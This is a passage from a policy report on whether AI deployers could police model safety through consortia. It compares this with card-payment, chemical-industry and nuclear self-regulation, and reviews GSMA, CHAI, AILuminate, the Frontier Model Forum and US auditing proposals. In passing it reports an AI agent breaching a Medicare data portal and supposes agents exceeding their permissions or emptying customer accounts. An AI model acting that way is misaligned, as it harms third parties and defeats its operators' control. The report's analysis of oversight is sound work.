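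The same dispute arose over Target, an American retailer. It passed its assessment in September 2013, and two months later thieves began stealing about 40 million card numbers from its shops. Two banks sued Trustwave, a security company that they said had assessed Target, but soon withdrew the case. If assessors face few consequences when a company they passed is later breached, they have less reason to check carefully.

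Many companies fall out of compliance between assessments. Verizon, which sells security assessments, reported that the share of organisations still meeting every requirement at an interim check fell from 55.4% in 2016 to 27.9% in 2019, then rose to 43.4% in 2020. Those figures predate the current version of the standard, whose last new requirements became compulsory in March 2025. They cover only Verizon's customers and other organisations it had data on, so they may not represent the whole industry.

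Removal from Visa's list was a mild penalty. Visa let Heartland continue to process payments under extra conditions and relisted it on 4 May, about seven weeks later. Heartland's chief executive assured customers that the delisting did not affect them. Electronic Payments International suggested that Visa might have acted more to protect itself against lawsuits than to punish anyone. Cutting off such a large processor would have disrupted many shops that were not at fault. An AI consortium would face similar pressure if a widely used model failed.

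The breach itself cost Heartland much more. By early 2010 it had recorded $139.4 million in related expenses, including a settlement of nearly $60 million with Visa and over $26 million in legal fees, according to Privacy Rights Clearinghouse's *Heartland Payment Systems*. Insurers had repaid about $30 million of this. A payment company therefore has a strong reason to prevent breaches, whatever its assessor says. That incentive depends on banks noticing stolen cards and tracing them to a particular company. Many of the harms that AI models cause to third parties would be much harder to notice and trace.

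PCI's contracts are still stronger than any a deployer consortium could easily arrange, because a shop loses many of its customers if it leaves Visa, while a bank could leave the consortium and buy the same AI models the next day. Cloud companies that resell models come closest to Visa's position.

### Chemicals: a safety code without penalties

In 1984 a gas leak at a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people. The American chemical industry's reputation fell sharply, and polls showed that most people did not distinguish between chemical companies. In 1989 the industry's trade association created a programme called Responsible Care, which every member had to adopt.

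The programme contained more than 100 management practices but did not specify results. A member had to reduce its waste, for example, but could decide by how much. Each company assessed its own progress and sent the association a report signed by its chief executive. A board member described the association's approach as a "velvet glove, but no iron fist". The association could expel a persistent offender, but King and Lenox found that it had never done so.

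King and Lenox tested whether this changed what companies released into the environment. They used federal records of toxic emissions from 3,606 plants, owned by about 1,500 companies, between 1987 and 1996. Only 130 of the companies were members in 1990, but members tended to be large and owned roughly a third of the plants. The researchers weighted each chemical by its toxicity, because a pound of arsenic does much more harm than a pound of alcohol. They then estimated how much a plant of a given size and type would normally emit, and measured how far each plant was above or below that level.

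Members tended to be dirtier than other companies in the same line of business. In King and Lenox's main comparison, they also improved more slowly. The difference was no longer statistically significant when the researchers compared each company with its own earlier record. That comparison depended on the few companies that joined or left after 1990, so it could easily have missed an effect. King and Lenox therefore did not insist that the programme worsened members' performance, but they found no sign that it helped.

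The industry as a whole cut its toxicity-weighted emissions by nearly half over the period. Members improved about as fast after 1990 as before, while other companies sped up. Members may have reported their emissions more honestly, which would have made them look dirtier. King and Lenox thought it more likely that some companies joined to be protected by a good reputation and then did little to earn it.

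Responsible Care may have done more to prevent accidents than to reduce pollution. There is some statistical evidence that members had fewer accidents between 1988 and 2001, even though their pollution rose compared with similar plants. One plausible reason is that an explosion wrecks the owner's plant and injures its workers, while most of the harm from pollution falls on the neighbours.

By 2002, only 25% of the programme's requirements went beyond the law, down from 87% in 1988, according to Quality Digest, and outsiders were calling for independent oversight. Members argued fiercely about outside certification, which the association made compulsory in 2005.

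Certification does not seem to have helped much. *Third-Party Certification and the Effectiveness of Voluntary Pollution Abatement Programs* (Vidovic, Delgado and Khanna, 2019) compared members with other chemical plants before and after the change, and found no discernible effect on emissions across 821 plants from 1996 to 2010. *The effects of third party certification on voluntary self-regulation of accidents* (Li, Khanna and Vidovic, 2018) found no significant effect on accidents at 1,136 facilities, though accidents are rare and the study could have missed a modest benefit. Certification probably had so little measured effect because certifiers checked whether a company had a proper management system, which it could have without emitting any less.

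### The three schemes compared

| | Nuclear operators (INPO) | Card payments (PCI DSS) | Chemicals (Responsible Care) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shared fate | Strong: one accident could threaten every plant | Weak: a breach mostly hurts one company and its banks | Moderate: companies share a bad reputation |
| Inspection | Long visits by INPO staff and other operators | An assessor whom the company hires, or self-assessment | Self-assessment at first, outside certifiers from 2005 |
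| Penalty | Embarrassment before other chief executives, higher premiums, referral to the NRC | Fines, extra conditions and large bills after a breach | Expulsion in theory |
| Secrecy | Grades and reports are secret, but the NRC has access | Assessment reports are private, but Visa lists compliant processors | Self-assessments went to the association |
| State backing | The NRC can fine or close a plant | Courts enforce the contracts | Pollution law applies, but no regulator enforces the code |

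The schemes differ in too many ways to show which feature matters most. But little changed in chemicals with inspection alone, or at the Peach Bottom nuclear plant with bad grades alone. Penalties can work even if members aren't harmed by each other's mistakes, as long as whoever imposes them controls something the members need, as Visa does. A deployer consortium would control very little, so it would depend more on its members caring about each other's mistakes.

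### Would one deployer's disaster hurt the others?

Suppose a bank's AI agent empties thousands of customers' accounts. Customers of other banks might stop trusting their own banks' agents, and a financial regulator might restrict agents at every bank. A retailer or hospital that used AI for other purposes would probably notice little change. Nash found that trade associations had adopted environmental codes only in industries that citizens and governments distrusted as a whole. Companies that deploy AI are not a single industry in this sense, so a group of banks or a group of hospitals would have more reason to police its members than one group for all deployers.

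The evidence so far suggests that one company's AI failure does little harm to other companies. In 2024 a Canadian tribunal ordered Air Canada to compensate a passenger whom its chatbot had misinformed about fares, with no obvious consequences for other airlines. Businesses also bought more AI in 2026 despite publicised failures of AI agents. For example, their share of OpenAI's revenue grew faster than the company had expected. Sales might have grown faster without those failures, and none of them was comparable to the Three Mile Island accident. Still, a deployer watching the market in 2026 had little reason to fear that another company's mistake would ruin its own business.

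A rough calculation shows how large that fear would need to be:

Loss at which policing pays = yearly cost per member / reduction in the yearly chance of a disaster

Suppose 100 deployers would each have to pay $100,000 a year to inspect one another, and inspections would cut the yearly chance that one of them has a disaster from 2% to 1%. Each member should then pay only if another member's disaster would cost it more than $10 million. The loss would easily exceed that for a nuclear operator that might have to close a reactor, but not for a shop that might have to switch off its chatbot for a week.

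Members could give themselves a financial stake in each other's safety by signing a contract to help compensate the victims of any member's disaster, as federal law requires of reactor owners. In this example, each would have to risk at least $10 million, creating a $1 billion fund. Few companies would join on those terms. A smaller fund could still pay victims, but it would not give members enough reason to inspect each other.

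Even when companies share a reputation, they can protect it without fixing the underlying problem. King and Lenox point out that fishermen suffer directly from overfishing, but chemical companies suffered from pollution only when it damaged their public image. They could protect that image with advertising as well as with cleaner plants. A deployer consortium could similarly respond to a scandal by promoting its certificate instead of improving its tests.

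Deployers share one strong interest, because a fault in a widely used model can expose many of them at once. Inspecting each other would not remove the fault, since the developer made the model. INPO is therefore a better precedent for developers, who train and run the models, than for deployers. Deployers could still adopt its practice of sharing every lesson without naming the plant.

### Insurers as enforcers

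An insurer can give a deployer a reason to care about a failed test even if no other deployer does. It could charge more to cover agents that run on untested models, or refuse to cover them. The insurer would set its own terms, so consortium members would not need to agree on a joint refusal that might break competition law.

Insurance cover for AI became less consistent in 2026. In January, Verisk, which drafts standard policy wording for American insurers, introduced optional exclusions for generative AI in general liability policies, which mainly cover injuries, property damage and harm such as libel. Depending on its wording, a separate cyber policy may still pay for a data leak that an AI agent causes. Some insurers do offer cover specifically for AI. Since 2025, insurers at Lloyd's of London have covered legal claims when an AI tool performs worse than expected, and Munich Re, a large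 reinsurer, has insured the performance of AI systems since 2018.

An insurance exclusion could itself encourage caution, because the deployer would bear the whole loss. Insurance without conditions has the opposite effect. Heartland's insurers repaid about 22% of the expenses it had recorded by early 2010, which reduced its loss from the breach.

Suppose a bank pays $2 million a year for AI cover, and its insurer offers 20% off if the bank uses only certified models. The bank would save $400,000, five times the $80,000 levy suggested earlier for a bank that spends $20 million on models. But if the insurer expects to pay out 60% of its premiums in claims, using certified models would have to cut those claims by a third to justify the discount. An insurer cannot easily check this from past claims, because developers replace their models every few months. Nuclear accidents are likewise too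 rare for NEIL to price from past claims, so it used INPO's grades instead. AI insurers could use a consortium's results in the same way, but only if they trusted the tests.

NEIL also had almost no competition, whereas an insurer that set strict conditions for AI deployers might lose them to a more lenient one. Conditions would be harder to avoid if they came from the few large reinsurers that take on part of other insurers' risks. Regulators could achieve the same by requiring deployers in risky fields to carry insurance that depends on a test.

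Insurers would be least useful for the worst harms, because every policy has a limit. In the earlier example, a $1 million test checks whether a model helps with biological weapons, and a fault could cause $10 billion of harm. An insurer that would pay at most $50 million bears 0.5% of that harm, so the test is worth about $300,000 to it. That is five times what the test was worth to the consortium's members, but less than it costs. A government that wanted the test would have to pay for it or make it compulsory.

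## How existing AI consortia compare

Mobile operators and American hospitals have each set up a body to evaluate AI models that other companies make. These are the closest examples of a deployer consortium. There is no public sign that either has led a member to reject a model. Developers and governments have started newer schemes, but these give deployers almost no role.

### The operators' benchmarks

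The GSM Association (GSMA), which grew out of the operators' 1987 agreement, launched its Open-Telco benchmarks in early 2025. GSMA's *Addressing the AI Accuracy Gap* describes general-purpose models that invented radio bands and suggested repairs that would have made a network fault worse.

Operators play roughly the same role they did for GSM, where they specified what they needed. For the second version, 12 operators submitted 34 use cases, according to GSMA (2025), and working groups turned the most popular ones into tests. In a test called TeleLogs, a model reads measurements from a faulty 5G network and picks the most likely cause from a list. In TeleYAML, the model turns an engineer's plain request into a configuration file, and another AI model grades the file. GPT-5, the best model overall at the time, scored 80 on TeleLogs but only 27 on TeleYAML.

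At the launch, the GSMA promised to evaluate safety as well as capability and energy use, but none of the seven benchmarks it now publishes tests safety. About 59% of their 16,866 questions are multiple-choice, covering telecom standards and research. A model could answer all of these correctly and still reveal a customer's location to a stranger. The next additions announced by the GSMA's head of AI were measures of energy use and speed (Powell, in *GSMA Open-Telco LLM Benchmarks ranks frontier AI models for Telco AI*). The GSMA has run at least one exercise closer to safety testing, in which about 40 people at its 2025 trade show tried to make a telecom model agree with false statements and often succeeded (Bariah, in *Building Trust in Telecom AI*).

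Operators may soon want more than this. Pearce (2026), in *Autonomous networks are one thing*, asks how much freedom operators can safely give an AI agent if they cannot prove what it did or that it stayed within its limits. The GSMA already offers simulated networks in which testers can watch an agent work. It could use them to test whether an agent stays within its permissions, for example by telling it to repair one base station and checking whether it changes the settings of another.

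The GSMA publishes scores but sets no pass mark, and members have no duty to act on the results. Powell said that operators often deploy AI that falls short of the accuracy, safety or efficiency they need (TelecomDrive, 2026). Deutsche Telekom, one of the operators behind the benchmarks, has moved OpenAI's models from trials into live calls, customer care and network automation (de Looper, 2026, *Deutsche Telekom scales OpenAI across its network*). Poor benchmark scores do not seem to have delayed any operator's deployment, though Deutsche Telekom may have had good results from its own tests, and customer care does not require much knowledge of radio standards.

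If operators did start buying based on the scores, they would have to change how they write the tests. AT&T and Huawei jointly led the group that wrote TeleLogs, and a small model that AT&T had adapted then came first on it. The GSMA takes this as evidence that specialised training works, which is plausible, since TeleLogs comes with more than 2,000 training examples. But a competitor that lost a contract because of its TeleLogs score would certainly object to AT&T's and Huawei's role in writing the test.

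*Telcos step up to the AI model challenge* (Pearce, 2026) reports that 18 operators had joined the wider Open Telco AI programme by September 2026. In November the GSMA signed a non-binding letter of intent on telecom AI with the International Telecommunication Union, with no money or timetable attached (de Looper, 2026, *GSMA and ITU sign letter of intent on telecom AI*). The programme's main purpose is to get operators to use more AI. Powell and Tiller, in *Scaling Telco AI from Ambition to Reality*, regret that only 16% of the industry's AI deployments are for running networks, which account for 34% of operating costs. An organisation with that aim has more reason to fix weak models than to tell members not to buy them.

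### Thirty laboratories for hospitals

The Coalition for Health AI (CHAI) had a much bolder plan. *A Nationwide Network of Health AI Assurance Laboratories* (Shah, Halamka et al., 2024) proposed that laboratories across the United States check whether medical AI is fair, effective and safe. Its co-authors included Brian Anderson, who soon became CHAI's chief executive, and two senior federal health officials. According to Healthcare Innovation's *CHAI Envisions Federated Network of 30 Assurance Labs*, CHAI expected to have about 30 laboratories within the year and to issue public report cards.

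The laboratories were to be at members such as Duke, Stanford and the Mayo Clinic (Duke University's *Formation of Coalition for Health AI (CHAI) as a Nonprofit*). This made technical sense because hospitals hold the patient records that a realistic test needs, and the varying results of Epic's sepsis model had shown why tests at several sites matter.

Fierce Healthcare's *CHAI's AI oversight ambitions falter with scrapped AI labs* reports that about 80 CHAI members met in October 2024 to discuss the laboratories. They were still asking who the main customers would be, who would pay and how poorer hospitals would get the results. At the time, Anderson was telling reporters that two laboratories would open by the end of the year.

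Four founding hospital groups, and perhaps others, had pledged $1.25 million to CHAI. Even if each of the four had pledged that much and CHAI had split it all evenly among the 30 laboratories, each laboratory would have received about $167,000. That is roughly half the lowest price Brundage and colleagues give for a basic assessment of one advanced AI model, though medical models are usually simpler to test.

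Fierce Healthcare's *CHAI collaborators open shop to validate algorithms* reported that CHAI certified its first testing partnership after 16 months. BeeKeeperAI, a software company, would test heart failure models on records from two medical schools. These tests could not show how a model would perform on a hospital's own patients.

By then CHAI had given up on the national network, although it did not announce the change until June 2025. Anderson later said that CHAI had expected doctors and nurses to want models tested before purchase, but that they were more interested in monitoring them afterwards. One well-funded hospital had told him it was spending millions of dollars a year to oversee a handful of models.

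The local work was the expensive part for these hospitals, and a shared test would have saved them little of it. An AI consortium should therefore ask potential members how much they now spend on each testing task before it designs anything.

#### Who would have controlled it

Many critics said CHAI would let large companies judge their smaller competitors. Gizmodo's *Inside the AI Healthcare Coalition That the Trump Admin Hates* quotes Jim O'Neill, then deputy health secretary, who said nobody should feel compelled to submit work "for the analysis of their competitors". An executive at Andreessen Horowitz, which invests in health start-ups, accused big corporations of trying to seize the market "under the guise of safety".

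Anderson replied that CHAI had no regulatory power, that joining was voluntary and that each company got only one seat in a working group. About 700 of CHAI's 3,000 members were start-ups. But the founding partners, including Amazon, Google and Microsoft, also had guaranteed seats on a board that advised the directors. O'Neill's objection was fair for any laboratory at a hospital that develops AI or partners with a company that does.

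Hospitals are also a minority in their own consortium. In January 2026, CHAI reported that 75% of its members described themselves as "industry". If all members voted in a single pool, that share would be enough to pass a proposal under 3GPP's 71% rule without any hospital's support. Some of these members, such as insurers, use AI as well as sell it, so the figure overstates the suppliers' share. The group that wrote CHAI's tests for AI agents is a clearer case. According to CHAI's *Use Case Work Groups* (2026), one of its eight leaders was from Duke, and most of the others were from companies that sell software or information to healthcare providers.

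#### Losing the government

The Biden administration supported the laboratories, and two of its officials were non-voting members of CHAI's board until July 2024. The Trump administration opposed them. In the Washington Examiner's *Harnessing AI to make America healthy again*, O'Neill and Marty Makary, then head of the Food and Drug Administration, accused the previous government of "regulatory outsourcing". They said taxpayers would not fund assurance laboratories or any other regulatory model that the department could not hold accountable. O'Neill told Politico "They don't speak for us", according to Becker's Hospital Review's *Trump administration seeks to sideline healthcare AI coalition*.

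O'Neill and Makary exaggerated when they said CHAI had received the power to regulate start-ups, because it never had legal authority to approve or block a product. Their attack was still effective. Microsoft and Amazon left, although Anderson says no hospital or other care provider has left and several have joined. The technology companies may have valued CHAI partly for its good relations with the federal government. The Global Certification Forum was less exposed to politics, since its certificate was useful as long as operators asked for it.

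In February 2026 CHAI told its partner companies to stop describing themselves as certified. Since then it has mainly published guidance, including a testing framework for AI agents in July (CHAI (2026)) and a playbook for adopting new AI tools in October (CHAI). The Joint Commission, which accredits American hospitals, launched a voluntary certificate that matches CHAI's advice. The certificate covers how a hospital manages AI, not the AI products themselves, according to Healthcare Innovation's *CHAI Releases AI Governance Playbooks; Joint Commission Launches Certification*. In the chemical industry, certifying companies' management systems had no measurable effect on their emissions, which is a discouraging precedent for this approach.

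Fierce Healthcare's account of these events relies partly on an anonymous executive, and its reporter took a job at a health AI company after starting work on the story. But Anderson himself called the laboratories a misstep.

### Banks

Banks have shared methods more than results. In 2019 Singapore's central bank brought together banks, insurers and technology companies in a consortium called Veritas, which published methods companies can use to check whether their own models treat customers fairly. FINOS, a non-profit whose members include large banks and technology companies, maintains an open catalogue of AI risks and controls. No banking body seems to test named AI models for its members and report which ones failed.

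Supervisors generally expect each bank to check the models it uses, including those it buys, so a bank could not leave this entirely to a consortium. It could use shared results as part of its own check, as telecom operators do with phone certificates.

### A published safety grade

MLCommons comes closer to providing a shared safety test. It is an engineering consortium best known for measuring how fast computers run AI, and its fee-paying members include chip makers, cloud companies and developers such as Google and Meta. In December 2024 it released AILuminate, a benchmark that covers 12 hazards, including violent crime, weapons, defamation, privacy breaches, and unqualified medical or legal advice.

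The first full version had about 24,000 prompts. MLCommons released half for practice and kept the other half secret, much like the mixture suggested earlier for permission tests. A group of AI models that MLCommons had trained for the purpose judged whether each answer broke the rules for its hazard. The share of bad answers then determined the grade:

| Grade | Share of answers that break the rules |
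|---|---|
| Excellent | Below 0.1% |
| Very good | Less than half the reference rate |
| Good | 0.5 to 1.5 times the reference rate |
| Fair | 1.5 to 3 times the reference rate |
| Poor | More than 3 times the reference rate |

The reference rate comes from small models that anyone can download. A grade of "good" therefore means that a model does about as well as they do, which may not be safe enough for a given use.

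The top grade is also difficult to measure. With 12,000 secret prompts, a model can give at most 11 bad answers and still be graded "excellent". If the judging models wrongly flagged one safe answer in 200, they would flag about 60 answers from a model that gave only safe ones. People would have to check the flagged answers before anyone could rely on the grade.

AILuminate is the best of the existing consortium tests in several respects. MLCommons runs the secret prompts itself, so a developer cannot choose a lenient tester, and the public can read the hazard definitions and compare models' grades. But the first version used single written prompts, so its grades are little help in judging agents or long conversations. No deployer has promised to refuse a model with a low grade. Deployers can join MLCommons, but they don't vote as a separate group, and companies that make or host models provide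 much of its funding.

### Outside testing on the developer's terms

The Frontier Model Forum describes several purposes for the outside testing that its members commission. An assessor may confirm the developer's work by repeating its tests or checking its reasoning. The assessor may also try its own methods, including attacks on the model's safeguards, or lend specialists to the developer's team. Lending specialists can improve the tests but gives outsiders no independent check.

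Under these arrangements, the developer chooses the assessor and decides when the assessment starts and how deep it goes. The Forum says assessors should get only "the minimum information necessary". It allows a developer's own staff to do some of the open-ended assessments if they are sufficiently independent of the team that ran the original tests. It expects findings to inform the developer's decision but does not require a bad finding to delay a release. It wants developers, assessors and policymakers to work together on improvements but does not mention the companies that buy the models.

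The Forum acknowledges that qualified assessors are scarce, that accreditation is at an early stage, and that a lack of technical standards makes different assessors' results hard to compare. Its members could fix some of these problems themselves, for example by agreeing on a minimum level of access for every assessor.

### A FINRA without the law behind it

In July 2026, Google DeepMind head Demis Hassabis called for an American body to test the most powerful AI systems before release. In September, OpenAI said it was working on the idea with Anthropic and Google (The Straits Times, *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body*, 2026). The companies tentatively call the body the Standards Authority for Frontier AI and hope to launch it by early 2027. It would set standards for testing models and reporting incidents, and certify outside auditors (Stan, *Google,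 OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI*, 2026).

The model is the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), a private body that polices American brokerage firms. FINRA has three things the AI companies have not yet arranged. Federal law requires nearly every firm that sells securities to the public to join. FINRA can fine, suspend or expel a member, and an expelled firm loses most of its business. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), a government agency, reviews FINRA's rules and hears appeals against its penalties.

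SEC supervision also protects FINRA's members. In 2024 a federal appeals court temporarily barred FINRA from expelling Alpine Securities before the SEC had reviewed the decision. The court was concerned that a private body could put a company out of business on its own authority. Courts have also shielded some securities rules from antitrust claims because the SEC supervises them. Rival AI developers that agreed to hold back a product would have no such protection unless Congress provided it.

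Stan reports that the developers first wanted federal oversight, but that plan stalled when a draft executive order won too little support inside the Trump administration. The developers have not said how the authority would enforce its decisions. If it told a member to delay a model for 60 days, the member could resign and start selling the model the next morning, with the same customers and legal rights.

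Deployers could supply some of the missing pressure by buying only from members in good standing. Smaller developers would then have to join a body that their largest rivals had founded. An independent board and a right of appeal to outsiders would reduce this problem but not remove it.

Even full legal powers do not guarantee good supervision. FINRA and its predecessor repeatedly examined Bernard Madoff's brokerage firm without uncovering his fraud, which he ran through an investment advice business that FINRA said was outside its authority. An AI authority that tested only released models could likewise miss harm from models that a developer keeps for itself.

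#### Should the industry police itself?

Hassabis argues that industry would have to provide most of the money, because testing at this scale takes enormous computing power and highly paid staff. The Food and Drug Administration lacked the people and money to check medical AI itself, which is partly why the Biden administration turned to CHAI. Developers also know their models best, and a private body can revise a test in weeks. While the government cannot agree on a plan, a private body might be the only one available.

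Aidan Gomez, who runs the Canadian developer Cohere, accused the largest American developers of forming a "cartel" in the name of safety. Gomez accepts that AI needs guardrails but asks who writes them and whose interests they protect. Cohere competes with the three founders, so it has a commercial reason to object, but the question still matters. A costly test could burden a small developer more than a large one, and the founders would have an incentive to choose tests that their own models can pass.

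Hassabis's case for industry money and Gomez's case against industry control are both good, and they can be reconciled. Developers could pay a fixed levy into an independent trust like the one suggested earlier for deployers.

### Auditors by 31 December

The US government has meanwhile asked developers to hire auditors. Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI, Anthropic and SpaceX signed a voluntary accord with the White House on 29 September 2026. In early December they agreed to these dates, according to Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*:

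| Date | What each company promised |
|---|---|
| 31 December 2026 | Form an internal safety team, hire an external auditor and announce a timetable for technical controls |
| 31 January 2027 | Have minimum internal standards for the controls, and aim to hold a review by an independent board committee |

Each of the six companies picks its own auditor, as factories did under Gujarat's old system, and the auditors have no deadline. Microsoft and Amazon are not among the six.

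Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, points out that the accord does not define who may act as an auditor, what independence means or how to handle conflicts of interest. One developer could commission a thorough investigation and another a brief review, and both would have kept their promise. Desai runs a company that sells AI audits and would gain from stricter rules on who may do them, but the accord does leave these terms undefined.

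The deadline could make the problem worse. The White House published the dates on 3 December, leaving the companies four weeks to sign contracts. Specialist AI evaluators are scarce, so some of the six may turn to accounting or cybersecurity firms, which know how to check whether a company follows its own procedures. Since the accord calls for auditors to assess whether internal controls work, a company could get a clean report without anyone outside it having thoroughly tested its newest model.

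### Laws that would license evaluators

In June 2026 a Republican and a Democrat in Congress released a draft bill called the Great American AI Act. It would have the Commerce Department's AI centre, CAISI, license and oversee evaluators called "independent verification organizations" (DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026)). CAISI would get $100 million a year from 2027 to 2029 (Nextgov's *Lawmakers propose AI framework that would preempt state laws for 3 years* (2026)). Large developers would need an audit every six months, and the auditors would get some protection from lawsuits (IAPP's *A view from DC*).

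Accounts differ on what the auditors would do. Nextgov describes checks on whether developers comply with transparency rules. Fathom's *Independent Verification Goes Mainstream* compares the process to a crash test, with auditors examining the models using their own methods. Fathom campaigns for this kind of verification and may have chosen the more ambitious reading. The difference matters because a developer can describe its safety procedures accurately and still release a dangerous model.

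The draft would also have let a state or federal attorney general ask a court to stop a model that a verifier found too dangerous, according to *The uncomfortable truth behind AI debate*, a Washington Examiner opinion piece in favour of the bill. Fathom says Anthropic wanted the government to be able to block such a model, while OpenAI proposed giving the government only an advisory role.

A July version of *The FRONTIER Act* (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026) defines a developer's safety framework in terms of catastrophic risks, which are largely the risks that deployers would be least willing to pay to test. Congress had not passed the bill by early December, and the newsletter Transformer reported that a revised version set no binding federal safety standards.

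States have moved in a similar direction. The Illinois legislature has passed a bill that requires independent audits of large developers. California's SB 813 began as a voluntary scheme offering companies some legal immunity if they met certified safety standards (Axios' *Bill spotlight* (2025)). In June 2026 its sponsor agreed to align it with a second bill, AB 1405, so that both would set common standards for assessors, according to MLex's *California lawmakers proposing third-party assessments of AI systems* (2026). News From The States' *‘Evaluators’ are supposed to keep AI from killing us all. No pressure* (2026) reported in October that lawmakers were still learning what evaluators do.

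Information Age reported in November that Australia is also planning tighter rules after an OpenAI agent breached a Medicare data portal. Such a breach harms a third party, so deployers elsewhere would have had little financial reason to test for it.

### Who picks the tester

Deployers have a formal role only in the schemes that test knowledge, give advice or publish a grade:

| Scheme | Who picks the tester | Role of deployers | After a bad result |
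|---|---|---|---|
| GSMA benchmarks | The GSMA runs the tests | Supply use cases and help write tests | Low place on a public leaderboard |
| CHAI's 2024 plan | Never settled | Members and hosts of the laboratories | Poor public report card |
| AILuminate | MLCommons runs the tests | Can join, with no separate vote | Low public grade |
| Frontier Model Forum members | The developer | None | The developer decides what to do |
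| Planned Standards Authority | Probably the developer, from certified auditors | None announced | Not announced |
| White House accord | The developer | None | The developer's team responds and its board reviews |
| June draft law | Probably the developer, from licensed organisations | None | A court could stop the model |

Licensing would keep out incompetent auditors, but lenient ones may still get the most work if developers can choose among licensed auditors. The Center for Democracy and Technology's *Proposals for Third-Party AI Assessment in 2026* (2026) adds that there is little agreement on which risks matter most or how they might arise, which would make it hard to decide who deserves a licence.

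Deployers could use the accord without waiting for a law. A large customer could ask each of the five signatories that sell AI models who its auditor is, what the audit covers and what other business it does with the auditor. Before renewing a contract, the customer could also ask to read the full report under a confidentiality agreement. If several customers separately asked for this, developers would have a commercial reason to hire auditors whose reports would withstand scrutiny, and the customers would not need to agree on a joint refusal.
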